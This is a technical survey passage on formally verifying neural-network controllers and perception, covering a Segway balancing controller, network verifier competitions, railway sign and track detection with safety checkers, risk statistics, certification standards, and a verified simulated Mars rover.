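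### Why exact refinement fails

If P is 0.9 and D is 0.1, for example, the conventional controller outputs 0.59 for the inputs 0.6 and 0.5. It has no trace in which those inputs lead to 0.584, the network's first output, so the network fails the refinement check there.

This is not bad luck with one pair of inputs. Over the whole input range, the sum in the hidden neuron is positive, so ReLU has no effect there and the network computes

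```
max(0, 0.9147·x + 0.0989·y − 0.0144)
```

This equals 0.9·x + 0.1·y only when both inputs are zero or the point (x, y) lies on one short line. Further training could bring the two formulas closer, but it would almost never make them identical.

The York team discretised the network because FDR cannot handle real numbers. The check then showed exact refinement in both directions, but coarse rounding can produce such agreement by itself. For example, 0.584 and 0.59 both round to 0.6 at one decimal place. The check is therefore good evidence that the processes are connected correctly, but not that the numbers are right.

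For the real-valued network, the team relaxed refinement. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, define the relaxed relation as

```
N conf(ε) C    means that    N refines Approx(ε, C)
```

The process Approx(ε, C) behaves like the conventional controller C, except that its output values may differ from C's by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the permitted outputs in the example range from 0.58 to 0.60, so 0.584 is acceptable. This tolerance applies only to output values. The network must still accept the same inputs and respond to them, because the comparison includes refusals as well as traces. A process that does nothing therefore does not conform, however large ε is. With ε = 0, conformance is ordinary refinement.

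### The laws that survive

Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, a 2023 conference paper, prove that the relaxed relation can follow ordinary refinement:

```
if  Q refines P  and  N conf(ε) Q   then  N conf(ε) P
```

Engineers can thus develop a conventional controller by exact steps, replace it with the network at the end, and know that the network is within ε of what the original specification allows.

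When two approximate steps follow one another, their tolerances add up, as they do for approximate models of trains. If a network is within 0.085 of the conventional controller, and a smaller network is within 0.085 of the first one, the smaller network may differ from the controller by as much as 0.17. The conformance relation with a fixed ε is therefore not transitive. It is not antisymmetric either, since two different controllers can each conform to the other. Attala concludes that the relation is unsuitable for comparing networks with each other.

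A more serious loss is that the relation, unlike ordinary refinement in CSP, is not compositional in general, so the rest of the system may need checking again after a replacement. Suppose another process switches off the motors whenever the tilt controller's output is below 0.585. The motors keep running when the conventional controller outputs 0.59 but stop when the network outputs 0.584. The difference of 0.006 leads to different events, which a tolerance on numerical values does not cover.

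The Segway's software has no such threshold on this output. It only adds the value to the results of the other two controllers, so the error reaches the motors without growing. For the simplified case where all the constants except P are zero, the team proved that the original software sets both motors to P times the measured tilt, as long as the tilt is recoverable. The version with the network has the same property to within the tolerance.

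### What Isabelle proves and what Marabou checks

Isabelle, the general theorem prover, handles the processes. The team used it to show that conformance follows from a single inequality about numbers:

```
|network(x, y) − (P·x + D·y)|  ≤  ε      for all x and y in the input range
```

The theorem is general, so nobody has to reason about events and refusals again for each new network of this kind.

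The network verifier Marabou then checks the inequality by searching for inputs that violate it. A ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Fixing one of these two cases for every neuron reduces the network to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. Two neurons give at most four combinations, but 300 could give about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

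The team found that Marabou could not compare the network with a formula for all real inputs at once, so they divided the input range into intervals. The conventional controller's output only rises as its inputs rise. Within a small box of inputs, it therefore lies between its value at the lowest corner and its value at the highest. For each box, Marabou looks for a network output that is

```
at least   the value at the lowest corner + ε
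or at most the value at the highest corner − ε
```

If no box contains a counterexample, the network is within ε everywhere. However, Marabou cannot express strict inequalities, so the search starts at ε + 10⁻⁶, which is the bound actually proved.

The 2023 paper and the thesis reverse which corner goes with which limit, which makes the check too lenient. For a controller that outputs its input, the interval from 0.50 to 0.51, and ε = 0.085, the 2023 condition accepts any network output between 0.415 and 0.595. An output of 0.594 for the input 0.50 would pass, although it is wrong by 0.094. The 2025 condition accepts only outputs between 0.425 and 0.585, which are within 0.085 of every value in the interval.

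The 2025 article reports an ε of 0.085 for the Segway with 100 intervals. Covering every pair of inputs takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 boxes, and the thesis counts one condition per pair of intervals. The 2025 article describes one query per interval, so it is unclear whether the team checked all the pairs.

The team published no running time for the Segway. For comparison, Attala measured how long verifiers took to prove a property of ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou took about 131 seconds and its predecessor, Reluplex, took about 1,349.

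The Segway's network is so small that it hardly needs a verifier. It computes a linear function cut off at zero, so its largest difference from the conventional controller must occur at one of six points: the four corners of the input range and the two points where the cut-off line meets the edge of that range. With the made-up constants 0.9 and 0.1, the largest difference is 0.015, at x = 0 and y = 1. The case study shows how the tools work together, but not how large a network they can handle.

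The tools do not yet work together automatically. RoboTool generates the process model for Isabelle, but the translation into the form used in the proofs was still in progress in 2025. Marabou can produce a certificate for its answers, and Attala and colleagues see checking these certificates in Isabelle as a step towards connecting the two tools. Until the certificates are checked in this way, the result depends on Marabou being free of errors.

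### What a difference of 0.085 allows

On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.085 is 8.5% of the full range. Suppose 0 stands for the strongest push backwards, 0.5 for no push and 1 for the strongest push forwards. When the robot is upright and the conventional controller outputs 0.5, the network may output anything from 0.415 to 0.585, which is a push of up to 17% of the strongest in either direction.

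The proved error limit of 0.085 allows the network to output 0.47 when the robot leans slightly and the conventional controller outputs 0.55, which would push the robot the wrong way. The network's actual error may well be smaller, since 0.085 is an upper limit and not a measurement. Near the upright position, where a balancing robot spends most of its time, the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will push in the right direction.

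### From one output to the whole motion

The bound limits each output for given inputs, but not how far the robot's motion can drift from its motion under the conventional controller, because a wrong output changes the tilt, which is the input for the next cycle. The 2023 paper makes this distinction when it compares the method with Dupont's approximate refinement, in which the tolerance applies to a position over time.

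A simple model shows how much depends on the rest of the system. Let x(k) be the tilt after k cycles. With the conventional controller, each cycle multiplies the tilt by a. The network adds an error of at most 0.01:

```
x(k+1) = a·x(k) + error,      |error| ≤ 0.01
```

If the robot starts upright and every error has the same sign and the maximum size, the tilt after k cycles is 0.01·(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹).

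| Cycles | a = 0.9 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |

For a = 0.9 the tilt never reaches 0.1, because each cycle removes a tenth of the earlier errors, whereas for a = 1.1 each cycle enlarges the earlier errors. The network satisfies the same output bound in both columns.

The condition |x| ≤ 0.1 is an invariant for a = 0.9, since 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. For a = 1.1, the same calculation gives 0.12, so the proof obligation fails. The conventional controller was already unable to balance the robot in this case, and the network closely copies it. A proof about the motion therefore needs a model of the robot's physics as well as the output bound, but the RoboChart model describes only the software. Even a stable loop may not tolerate a large ε. For a = 0.9, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.085 raises the bound on |x| from 0.1 to 0.85.

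Slides by Daggitt (2026) show how the two parts can be joined, using a car that has to stay on the road. For inputs x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, a verifier such as Marabou has to prove

```
|controller(x, y) + 2·x − y|  <  1.25
```

This again compares the network's output with a conventional formula, y − 2·x, with a tolerance of 1.25. Induction over a model of the car then shows that the car is still on the road after any number of valid observations. Daggitt derives the tolerance from what the proof about the car requires, whereas the Segway's ε comes from what the network achieves.

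Other tools check the network and the physics together, usually over a limited time. They use reachability analysis, as Stankaitis did for his train controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers an annual competition in which such tools analyze systems described by differential equations and controlled by feed-forward networks.

### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is the main competition for verifying neural networks in isolation. A typical task consists of an image, a network that classifies it, and a limit on how much each pixel may change. The tool must prove that no allowed change alters the classification, or find one that does. Other tasks concern safety rules, such as those for ACAS Xu.

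Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 25 sets of tasks and a ranking of seven tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank thirteen. The leading places were:

| Place | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
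| 2 | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| 3 | PyRAT | PyRAT |
| 4 | CORA | NeuralSAT |

Marabou did not compete in either year. α,β-CROWN calculates linear upper and lower bounds for each layer, largely on graphics processors. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It accepts recurrent networks, transformers and convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. The competition's tasks range from the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 hidden neurons each, to the image classifier VGGNet-16, with about 138 million weights.

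These sizes can be misleading because the difficulty of verification also depends on the range of inputs. A robustness task covers only small changes to one image, so most neurons stay in the same mode throughout. The questions about the Segway and the highway car cover every input in the permitted range, which makes them much harder to answer for a network of the same size. For networks and inputs too large for its exact methods, the tool NNV offers a statistical method, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

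Verifiers can also be wrong. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. But it isn't always clear which answer is correct, because many proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. A counterexample close to the limit may be valid in one program and invalid in another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it doesn't count against a tool that proved that none exists, so both tools can score.

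For the Segway, rounding is a minor concern. Attala ran the network in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs, and the results differed by at most a millionth.

Two recent developments would help with verifying controllers. Version 2 of VNN-LIB, the language in which the competition states its tasks, appeared in 2026 and can express arithmetic relations and include several networks in one task. With a verifier that supports it, engineers should be able to state the comparison with P·x + D·y directly, without cutting the input range into boxes. The other development concerns networks that serve as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves, which proves that the system settles. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique more than halved the time needed to verify such networks. A Lyapunov proof covers the whole motion, which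 the output bound for the Segway does not.

### A controller to copy

The York method needs a conventional controller that already does the job. For the Segway, this is a formula with two multiplications and one addition, so replacing it with a network saves nothing. The method is better suited to systems like ACAS Xu, where, Attala notes, networks replaced an earlier design based on large tables and needed about a thousandth of the storage. The networks can then be compared with the earlier design.

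In their British Computer Society talk, *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) give other reasons for using networks: they can cope with unstructured surroundings, adapt to new situations and work directly from raw sensor data. Engineers mostly have no satisfactory conventional controller for these situations. Where they do have one, the method can show that a network copies its model well, but a network that learned to balance better than the model would fail the check as soon as their outputs differed by more than ε.

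There is usually no formula that specifies the correct output of a perception network. A formula gives the controller's correct output for a tilt of two degrees, but none determines from the pixels of a camera image whether a person is standing on the track. Attala therefore limits the method to control networks and regards the specification of recognition networks as an open problem.

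## Trains that detect signs, track and obstacles with cameras

Bocault (2024) distinguishes machine learning that assists railway staff, such as by predicting when equipment needs maintenance, from machine learning that takes over a task people do now. One such task is watching the track ahead, and a driverless train needs another way to do this wherever people, animals or vehicles can get onto the rails. Driverless metros mostly avoid the problem by using tunnels and platform doors.

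### No formula for a stop sign

As with the camera at the gate, the safety requirement is a gluing invariant:

```
perceived = go  ⇒  signal = go
```

Both sides are ordinary variables, one in the train's computer and one in the model of the track. To prove that a network preserves the invariant, however, someone would have to prove a statement about images:

```
image shows a stop sign  ⊢  network(image) ≠ go
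```

A network verifier can at least attempt the right-hand side, which is a calculation, but the left-hand side has no definition in terms of pixels. A stop sign can be near or far, wet, dirty, lit from behind or half hidden by a mast. A formula that covered all these cases would itself be a sign detector, and engineers could use it instead of the network. Robustness proofs don't solve this problem, because a network can give the same wrong answer after every small change to the image.

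KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, had the same difficulty with obstacle detection. In the University of Düsseldorf's final report, *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) conclude that the correctness of obstacle detection cannot be described mathematically. They therefore modelled the system around the neural network, including the decision to brake, and relied on tests to check the network itself.

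### A locomotive in a shunting yard

The project's B model describes a locomotive that drives itself through a shunting yard. One part of the model contains the signals, switches, obstacles and derailers, another the perception system, and a third the steering. The model treats the network as a black box and represents only its possible results. In simplified form:

```
detect_correct(s)   when s is in view   then perceived(s) := signal(s)
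detect_wrong(s)     when s is in view   then perceived(s) := another value
ignore(s)           when s is in view   then skip
```

If all three events can occur at every signal, the invariant is false, because the network can misclassify "stop" as "go". The team dealt with this in two ways.

One approach was to assume that the train makes no recognition errors. The team used ProB to check that no dangerous situation arises if the train moves forward only after it has correctly recognised all signals, switches, obstacles and the course of the track. ProB confirmed this for reduced versions of the model, such as one in which the train knows the signal positions in advance, but the full model had too many states to check. The result therefore covers only the steering, in small yards and with perfect perception.

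The other was to assign probabilities to the errors and simulate many random runs. At first the team set these probabilities by hand, depending on the distance to the signal. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a real network, a YOLOv8 object detector they had trained on railway signs. In each step, a program picked a random image that matched the model's current state, and the network's output triggered the corresponding event.

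They tried two protective measures. A shield knows where the signals are and stops the train if the network finds none at an expected position. A certificate checker examines each detection and rejects those it cannot confirm. Each row of the table is based on 500 runs:

| Shield | Checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 | 500 |
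| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 |
| Yes | Except for stop signs | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 |

The trains in the top row scored perfectly on safety because they hardly moved. In every run, the network soon detected a stop sign that wasn't there, and the train halted.

The shield alone did better than the shield and checker together, which surprised the team. They found the cause by replaying the runs. The network correctly read a signal as "go", and the shield accepted it. When the signal changed to "stop", the network detected the change, but the checker wrongly rejected the new detection, so the train drove past the signal relying on the old one. The same fault occurred in the gate example, where the gate opened while the sensor still read "closed". A safer shield would probably have to let each "go" expire unless the network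 confirms it again.

The project's final report says that the shield reduces the effect of wrongly rejected detections. In these runs, the shield made no measurable difference once the checker was on, with 63.2% of runs safe without the shield and 63.0% with it.

These percentages do not estimate the accident rate in a real yard. The environment changed in a quarter of all steps, so signals probably changed back to "stop" in front of the train far more often than they do in practice. The images were also sampled at random rather than taken from a continuous ride. Gruteser and colleagues had some success with a commercial train simulator, but found it hard to synchronise with the discrete states of the B model.

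### Evidence that a simple program can check

The checker follows an architecture called certified control, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2021. The network supplies its answer with supporting evidence, called a certificate, which a simple program without learned parts tests. Engineers need to verify only the simple program.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied this to three shunting signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit the train to pass. All three contain two half-circles and differ only in the angle at which these appear. The certificate consists of the image, the name of the sign and a rectangle around it. The checker cuts out the rectangle, finds the outlines in it with conventional image processing, and looks for two outlines that satisfy these conditions:

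```
area        the two differ by at most 20%
angle       the two differ by at most 20%
size        within set limits relative to the image
overlap     none
direction   both within 18° of the expected angle:
            0° for Sh0,  45° for Sh1,  90° for Wn7
```

The permitted directions for the three signs do not overlap, so the same pair of outlines cannot count as both "stop" and "go". But a stop sign that appears tilted by 27 degrees could pass as Sh1 if the network also misclassified it.

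The condition on the two angles is strictest for the stop sign, because the tolerance is 20% of the angle and the stop sign's angle is small. If one half-circle appears at 2 degrees, the other must lie between 1.6 and 2.4 degrees. At 45 degrees, the tolerance is 9 degrees either way. If the program follows the published formula, this may help explain why Gruteser and colleagues saw the checker repeatedly reject some correct stop signs.

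For a larger evaluation, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, generated their own test data, since public railway data sets did not include these signs. They altered a small number of sign pictures and pasted them onto views from locomotive cabs, which gave 45,472 images with 74,935 signs. Some of the signs were so dark or blurred that they were barely visible. The results for three sizes of network were:

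| Parameters in the network | Correct detections, no checker | False detections, no checker | Correct detections, with checker | False detections, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 40,563 | 17,440 | 32,902 | 1 |
| 11.2 million | 49,052 | 3,044 | 39,843 | 1 |
| 25.9 million | 41,598 | 10,135 | 37,793 | 0 |

The checker let through two of 30,619 false detections, but it also rejected 9% to 19% of the correct ones. With the smallest network, the share of signs that the system found and correctly identified fell from 54% to 44%. The article reports that recall (the share of real signs found) fell only from 0.71 to 0.66, but that calculation leaves out the 7,661 correct detections the checker rejected.

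In one false detection that the checker accepted, the image meets every condition for a stop sign but does not show one. A tolerance below 8 degrees would have excluded it. A false stop sign only causes a delay, whereas a missed one can cause a collision. The checker cannot catch missed signs because they produce no certificate to examine. The smallest network produced no detection for about 17,000 signs. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other measures, such as a map of signal positions.

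The researchers have not yet proved that the program implements the conditions correctly. They expect this to be easy if the underlying outline detection, which is widely used but unverified, is assumed to work. Such a proof would show that the program finds two half-circles at the expected angle, not that the picture contains a sign. The method also depends on the simple shape of these signs, whereas a person on the track, for example, has no fixed outline. The journal article describes plans to extend the method to other objects, but according to the project's final report, this has little prospect of success.

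### A controller that looks for rails

Standard-gauge rails are always about 1,435 millimetres apart, which helps in checking a detected track. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes a controller that uses this spacing. A neural network predicts the path of the track ahead, and a component developed in the B method accepts the prediction only if it meets physical and geometric constraints. ClearSy built the proof of concept under the direction of the International Union of Railways.

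*New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes how the controller checks the path that the network proposes from one camera's image. The controller looks in a second camera's image for rails along the left and right edges of the path. It then checks that the path fits two parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with no bend or slope that a railway could not have. If both checks pass, it calculates how far the path extends. Otherwise, it reports a free distance of zero. Using two cameras also guards against a camera that has failed or points the wrong way, because the path would then not match the rails in the other image.

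Written as events, the design looks roughly like this:

```
propose   for any path p                                then path := p
accept    when rails_visible(path) ∧ geometry_ok(path)  then free := length(path)
reject    when either check fails                       then free := 0
```

The required invariant is that `free` never exceeds the distance that is really free. Since `propose` permits any path whatever, the network's training is irrelevant to the proof, like the weights of the highway driver. What remains is the obligation for `accept`:

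```
rails_visible(path), geometry_ok(path)  ⊢  length(path) ≤ distance really free
```

Henon's slides divide the argument into four claims: a path that passes the checks is a free track, the geometric formulas are right, the code implements them, and the computer executes the code safely. Development in B addresses the code. No prover can establish the first claim, because it depends on what the world looks like. The controller checks the visibility, gauge, parallelism, curvature and slope of the rails, but nobody has proved that these checks are enough. Henon simply asserts that only a free track can look like two parallel lines, spaced at the track gauge, in front of the train.

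If the network proposed a neighbouring track, the checks as described would pass, because that track also has the right gauge and sensible curves. The controller would then report the free distance on a track the train is not using. Requiring the path to start under the train would exclude most such cases, but not those where the network proposes the wrong branch of a switch. The slides mention that multiple tracks need further details but do not give them.

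An object lying between the rails is also a problem, because it may not hide either rail from a camera in the middle of the train. The path beyond the object could then still pass every check. The assumption is much easier to examine than a network with millions of parameters, but it seems to be false as stated.

The distance calculation has limits of its own. In a simple camera model with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, rails at distance z metres appear 1,435/z pixels apart:

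| Distance | Rail spacing in the image | Calculated distance if the spacing is one pixel too small |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 28.7 pixels | 52 m |
| 100 m | 14.4 pixels | 107 m |
| 200 m | 7.2 pixels | 232 m |

An overestimate of 32 metres violates the invariant, so the controller has to subtract the largest possible error. Henon attributes the poor accuracy to cameras without zoom.

The team trained the network on only 650 images from a train game, and the network reached about 90% accuracy. In this design, a bad proposal mostly reduces availability, because the controller rejects it and the train slows down. Lecomte says the work is ongoing and that industrial use needs more of it. ClearSy (2026) describes a different system for the ECOTRAIN, a light rail shuttle. This system scans a section of track by radar and compares the result with a reference image.

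### Error rates in a model of the whole system

If perception errors cannot be ruled out, engineers can measure how often they occur and calculate the consequences. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They show the network many images for which they know the aircraft's true position and heading, and count its answers:

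```
                                images of state s with answer y
probability of y in state s  =  ───────────────────────────────
                                     all images of state s
```

These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the centre line. The size of the network doesn't matter, because only its outputs enter the model.

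The same network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An equal mixture of the two sets would give about 73%, which is accurate for neither condition. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each condition and bound the risk for any sequence of conditions. Someone still has to think of every condition and collect images of it, so the calculation does not cover snow, for example, if there are no images of snow. Leuschel and colleagues likewise note that KI-LOK's error rates hold only if the test data are representative.

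A controller can also react to how reliable each answer is. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues run quick checks on every answer, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds 80%. They measure the error rate separately for answers that pass and answers that fail, then generate a controller that acts more cautiously after a failed check. Their mobile robot must have at least a 90% probability of completing its journey without a collision. That is reasonable for a robot whose collisions do little harm, but a railway needs a much higher probability.

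Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, aim at a railway target. They consider freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h and allow at most 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. Their detector has three modules, each with one neural network and one conventional image processing program. The train brakes if any of the six channels reports an obstacle. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day:

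```
one module misses          0.04 × 0.04          =  0.0016
all three modules miss     0.0016³              ≈  4.1 × 10⁻⁹
missed per hour            2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹    ≈  3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰
```

This is about 300 times better than the target, even though each component fails once in 25 attempts. However, the multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 were invisible to all six channels, perhaps a dark object on dark ballast, such obstacles alone would cause about 8 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, 83 times the target rate. To meet the target, fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000 can be invisible to all six.

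Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence that compares which pixels each channel relied on. If the choices are related, the engineers retrain the network. But two channels can rely on different pixels and both miss the same dark object. Testing for shared failures directly would require about 2.5 million varied obstacle images, with no image in which both channels miss the obstacle. A 4% error rate is easy to measure, so the main difficulty is showing that the channels fail independently.

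Proof can reduce the amount of testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency brake that takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, so is the median, whatever the network outputs. For example, if a car is 30 metres ahead and the readings are 30.5, 29.6 and 80 metres, the median is 30.5. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy for sufficiently wide cars and the laser's in air without rain or snow. Vin and colleagues prove that the brake's perception is correct under those conditions and run all their simulated tests under the remaining ones. For the same computing budget, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at random.

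### How many hours a test would take

Testing a complete train avoids assumptions about independence, but it requires many hours without a dangerous failure. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5%, so T must be at least about 3/λ.

| Rate to be shown | Failure-free hours | One train running without a break |
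|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years |

Safety integrity level 4, the highest for railways, covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Even 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure would support only the less demanding end of that range, 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 1,000 trains running 20 hours a day would take 41 years to accumulate those hours. A single dangerous failure would raise the total required to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

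Images are quicker to collect than hours of operation, but the same statistical calculation applies. With the largest network, Roßbach and Leuschel's checker accepted 37,793 detections, none of them false. At 95% confidence, this shows a false acceptance rate below about one in 12,600. For a locomotive that passes ten signs an hour, the bound is 8 × 10⁻⁴ false acceptances per hour, about 80,000 times the upper limit for level 4. The bound also holds only if real signs resemble the generated ones. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that showing a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹² would take around 10¹³ samples.

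They chose 10⁻⁷, the limit for level 3, because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They expect official limits for obstacle detection to be no stricter. KI-LOK instead aimed to make the locomotive at least as safe as one with a human driver. That may be a fairer standard, but it requires knowing how often drivers miss things.

### What the standards accept

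The European railway standards leave little room for a learned component with a safety function. Henon points out that under these standards engineers are expected to control the design process, address all known sources of error and match each piece of software to a detailed specification. A trained network has no such specification. Gleirscher and colleagues note that duplicating the network does not solve the problem, because EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against mistakes a network has learned. They concluded in 2023 that the railway standards alone could not support certifying an obstacle detector like theirs. In December 2025, Lecomte still described current railway safety standards as requiring transparent, fully specified designs.

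Lecomte's controller is an attempt to work within those rules. In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), ClearSy argues that safety rests solely on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works internally. This could make the highest safety levels achievable, but only if an assessor accepts the claim that only a free track passes the checks. Lecomte's study does not cover the full certification process.

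Road vehicles had more applicable standards by 2023. Gleirscher and colleagues list ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, and say that the US Department of Transportation has approved all three for certifying autonomous vehicles. They use ISO 21448 to argue that safety depends on the choice of training and validation data as well as on the program. They found no approved certification standard for autonomous trains or aircraft at that time.

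ANSI/UL 4600 is meant for autonomous products of every kind, not only cars, and it allows a safety argument to include the errors that remain after training. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose using it for freight trains, alongside the railway standards for the conventional parts. Because ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical limits, they had to take their target of 10⁻⁷ from railway research.

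## A planetary rover verified in parts, and models written with language models

A robot that explores on its own needs software for message handling, route planning, decision-making and usually image recognition. No single verification method suits all of this software. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) therefore used a different method for each part of a simulated Mars rover.

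### Four checks on a simulated rover

Operators on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, although a message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach it. The team extended an existing simulation of the rover with a program that makes these decisions on board. The simulated rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It must skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high and must not open its arm or camera mast in strong wind.

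| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Decision program | AJPF, a model checker for such programs | After the command to go to A, the program eventually believes that the rover is at A |
| Link between the decision program and its surroundings | Proof in Dafny, a program verifier | The program selects no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to wheels, arm and mast | CSP model, checked with FDR | After sending a task to the arm, the sender eventually receives a result |
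| Running simulation | Monitors | Wind and radiation readings are never negative |

AJPF checks the decision program itself, but Dafny and FDR check separate models because the team considered it infeasible to verify the rover's C++ and Python code directly. The monitors partly make up for this by checking some of the Dafny model's assumptions during a run.

The first property in the table concerns the program's belief about the rover's position, not the position itself. If the rover estimates its position from its wheel movements and the wheels slip in sand, the property can hold even when the estimate is wrong. The link between the belief and the actual position is another gluing invariant, and none of the four checks covers it.

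The Dafny proof also shows that the rover is never at B while the radiation there is too high. In the model, radiation at B decays over time. If it could rise while the rover was there, the invariant would be false before the rover could leave.

The CSP example is less convincing. The process printed for the property about results is

```
send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP
```

where SKIP means successful termination. It ends when the arm executes the task and contains no event for a returned result, so it seems to express a different property on the team's list: that the right part of the rover carries out the task.

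### Decisions made from beliefs and plans

The decision program is a belief-desire-intention agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described humans as planning agents. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives the usual definitions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. In the program, all three are just stored data. The programmer also writes plans, which determine what the agent does given its beliefs and goals.

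A plan for the rover might look like this, first in ordinary words and then as an Event-B event:

```
to inspect B, if I do not believe that B has high radiation, move to B

choose_B   when  inspect_B ∈ goals ∧ high_radiation_B ∉ beliefs
           then  intention := move_to_B
```

The translation is easy because the plan already consists of a guard and an action. If there are finitely many beliefs, goals and plans, a model checker can check every combination. Engineers can also copy a neural network's arithmetic into a model, as the York team did for the balancing robot, but the copy contains weights instead of conditions, so a verifier has to search the range of possible inputs to find out when the network would send the rover to B.

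Readable conditions also make mistakes easier to find. The guard above is true both when the rover has measured low radiation at B and when it has never measured anything there. A safer plan would require a positive belief that the radiation is low. An engineer can see this flaw by reading one line, which is impossible with a table of weights.

AJPF cannot check a property for "any waypoint", so Cardoso, Farrell and their team had to state the arrival property three times, once each for waypoints A, B and C. An Event-B proof could cover any number of waypoints. *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (2026) takes a step towards such a proof by representing the syntax of belief-desire-intention agents using theories, the same kind of extension that Dupont's framework uses for real numbers and differential equations. In its example, the beliefs concern the agent's position and nearby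 hazards, a desire might be to reach an inspection site, and the intention is the current navigation plan.

Such agents cannot replace all learned components. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes a trade-off between explicit reasoning, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which typically scales better. Someone has to write every plan by hand, and plans cannot perform perceptual tasks such as recognising a rock in a photograph.

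### Joining the results

The Curiosity study did not combine its results into a single theorem. In a separate paper, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, proposed contracts for this purpose. A contract states what a part assumes about its inputs (A) and what it guarantees about its outputs (G). When the output of part 1 is the input of part 2, the rule for joining them is:

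```
A1 ⇒ eventually G1
A2 ⇒ eventually G2
G1 ⇒ A2
────────────────────
A1 ⇒ eventually G2
```

The third line is the joint. Whatever the first part guarantees has to be enough for the second part to work.

The example is an inspection rover on a grid. An obstacle detector passes its results to a planner, and an agent chooses one of the planner's routes. Applying the rule twice shows that if the detector receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest path to the goal. The team verified the planner in Event-B and the agent with tools for agent programs. They left the detector to testing because it may contain a learned component. The result therefore depends on an unproved guarantee that the detector reports every obstacle.

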